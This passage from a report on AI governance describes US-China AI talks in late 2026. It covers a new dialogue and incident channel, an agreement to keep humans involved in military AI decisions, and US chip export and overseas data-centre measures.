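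The United States and China, the two states that matter most, were holding their own talks. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that they had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed at their summit that week on the incident channel and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. When a journalist asked on 8 October when the new dialogue would first meet, the Foreign Ministry referred the question to another department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

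Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side had explained how it would work. The next day Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from his earlier position. KJZZ reports that he gave no details of what they would cover or when the two countries would negotiate them.

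The Taiwanese news site udn reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed a second round of talks between officials for 27 November. It is unclear from public reports whether the talks took place, and neither government is known to have announced a result. The presidents were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel could still be useful to a later agreement. In 1938 the naval powers asked Japan directly whether it was breaking their limits. A government worried about an unexplained data centre could use the channel to ask a similar question, though the announcements do not oblige the other side to answer.

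The United States acted alone in taking the measures that most affected outsiders' ability to train. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Four days later Trump announced penalties for companies that build data centres outside the United States. Both measures could leave other states with fewer chips for a large training run, but the administration adopted them to protect the American lead, and American developers could still train as much as they liked.
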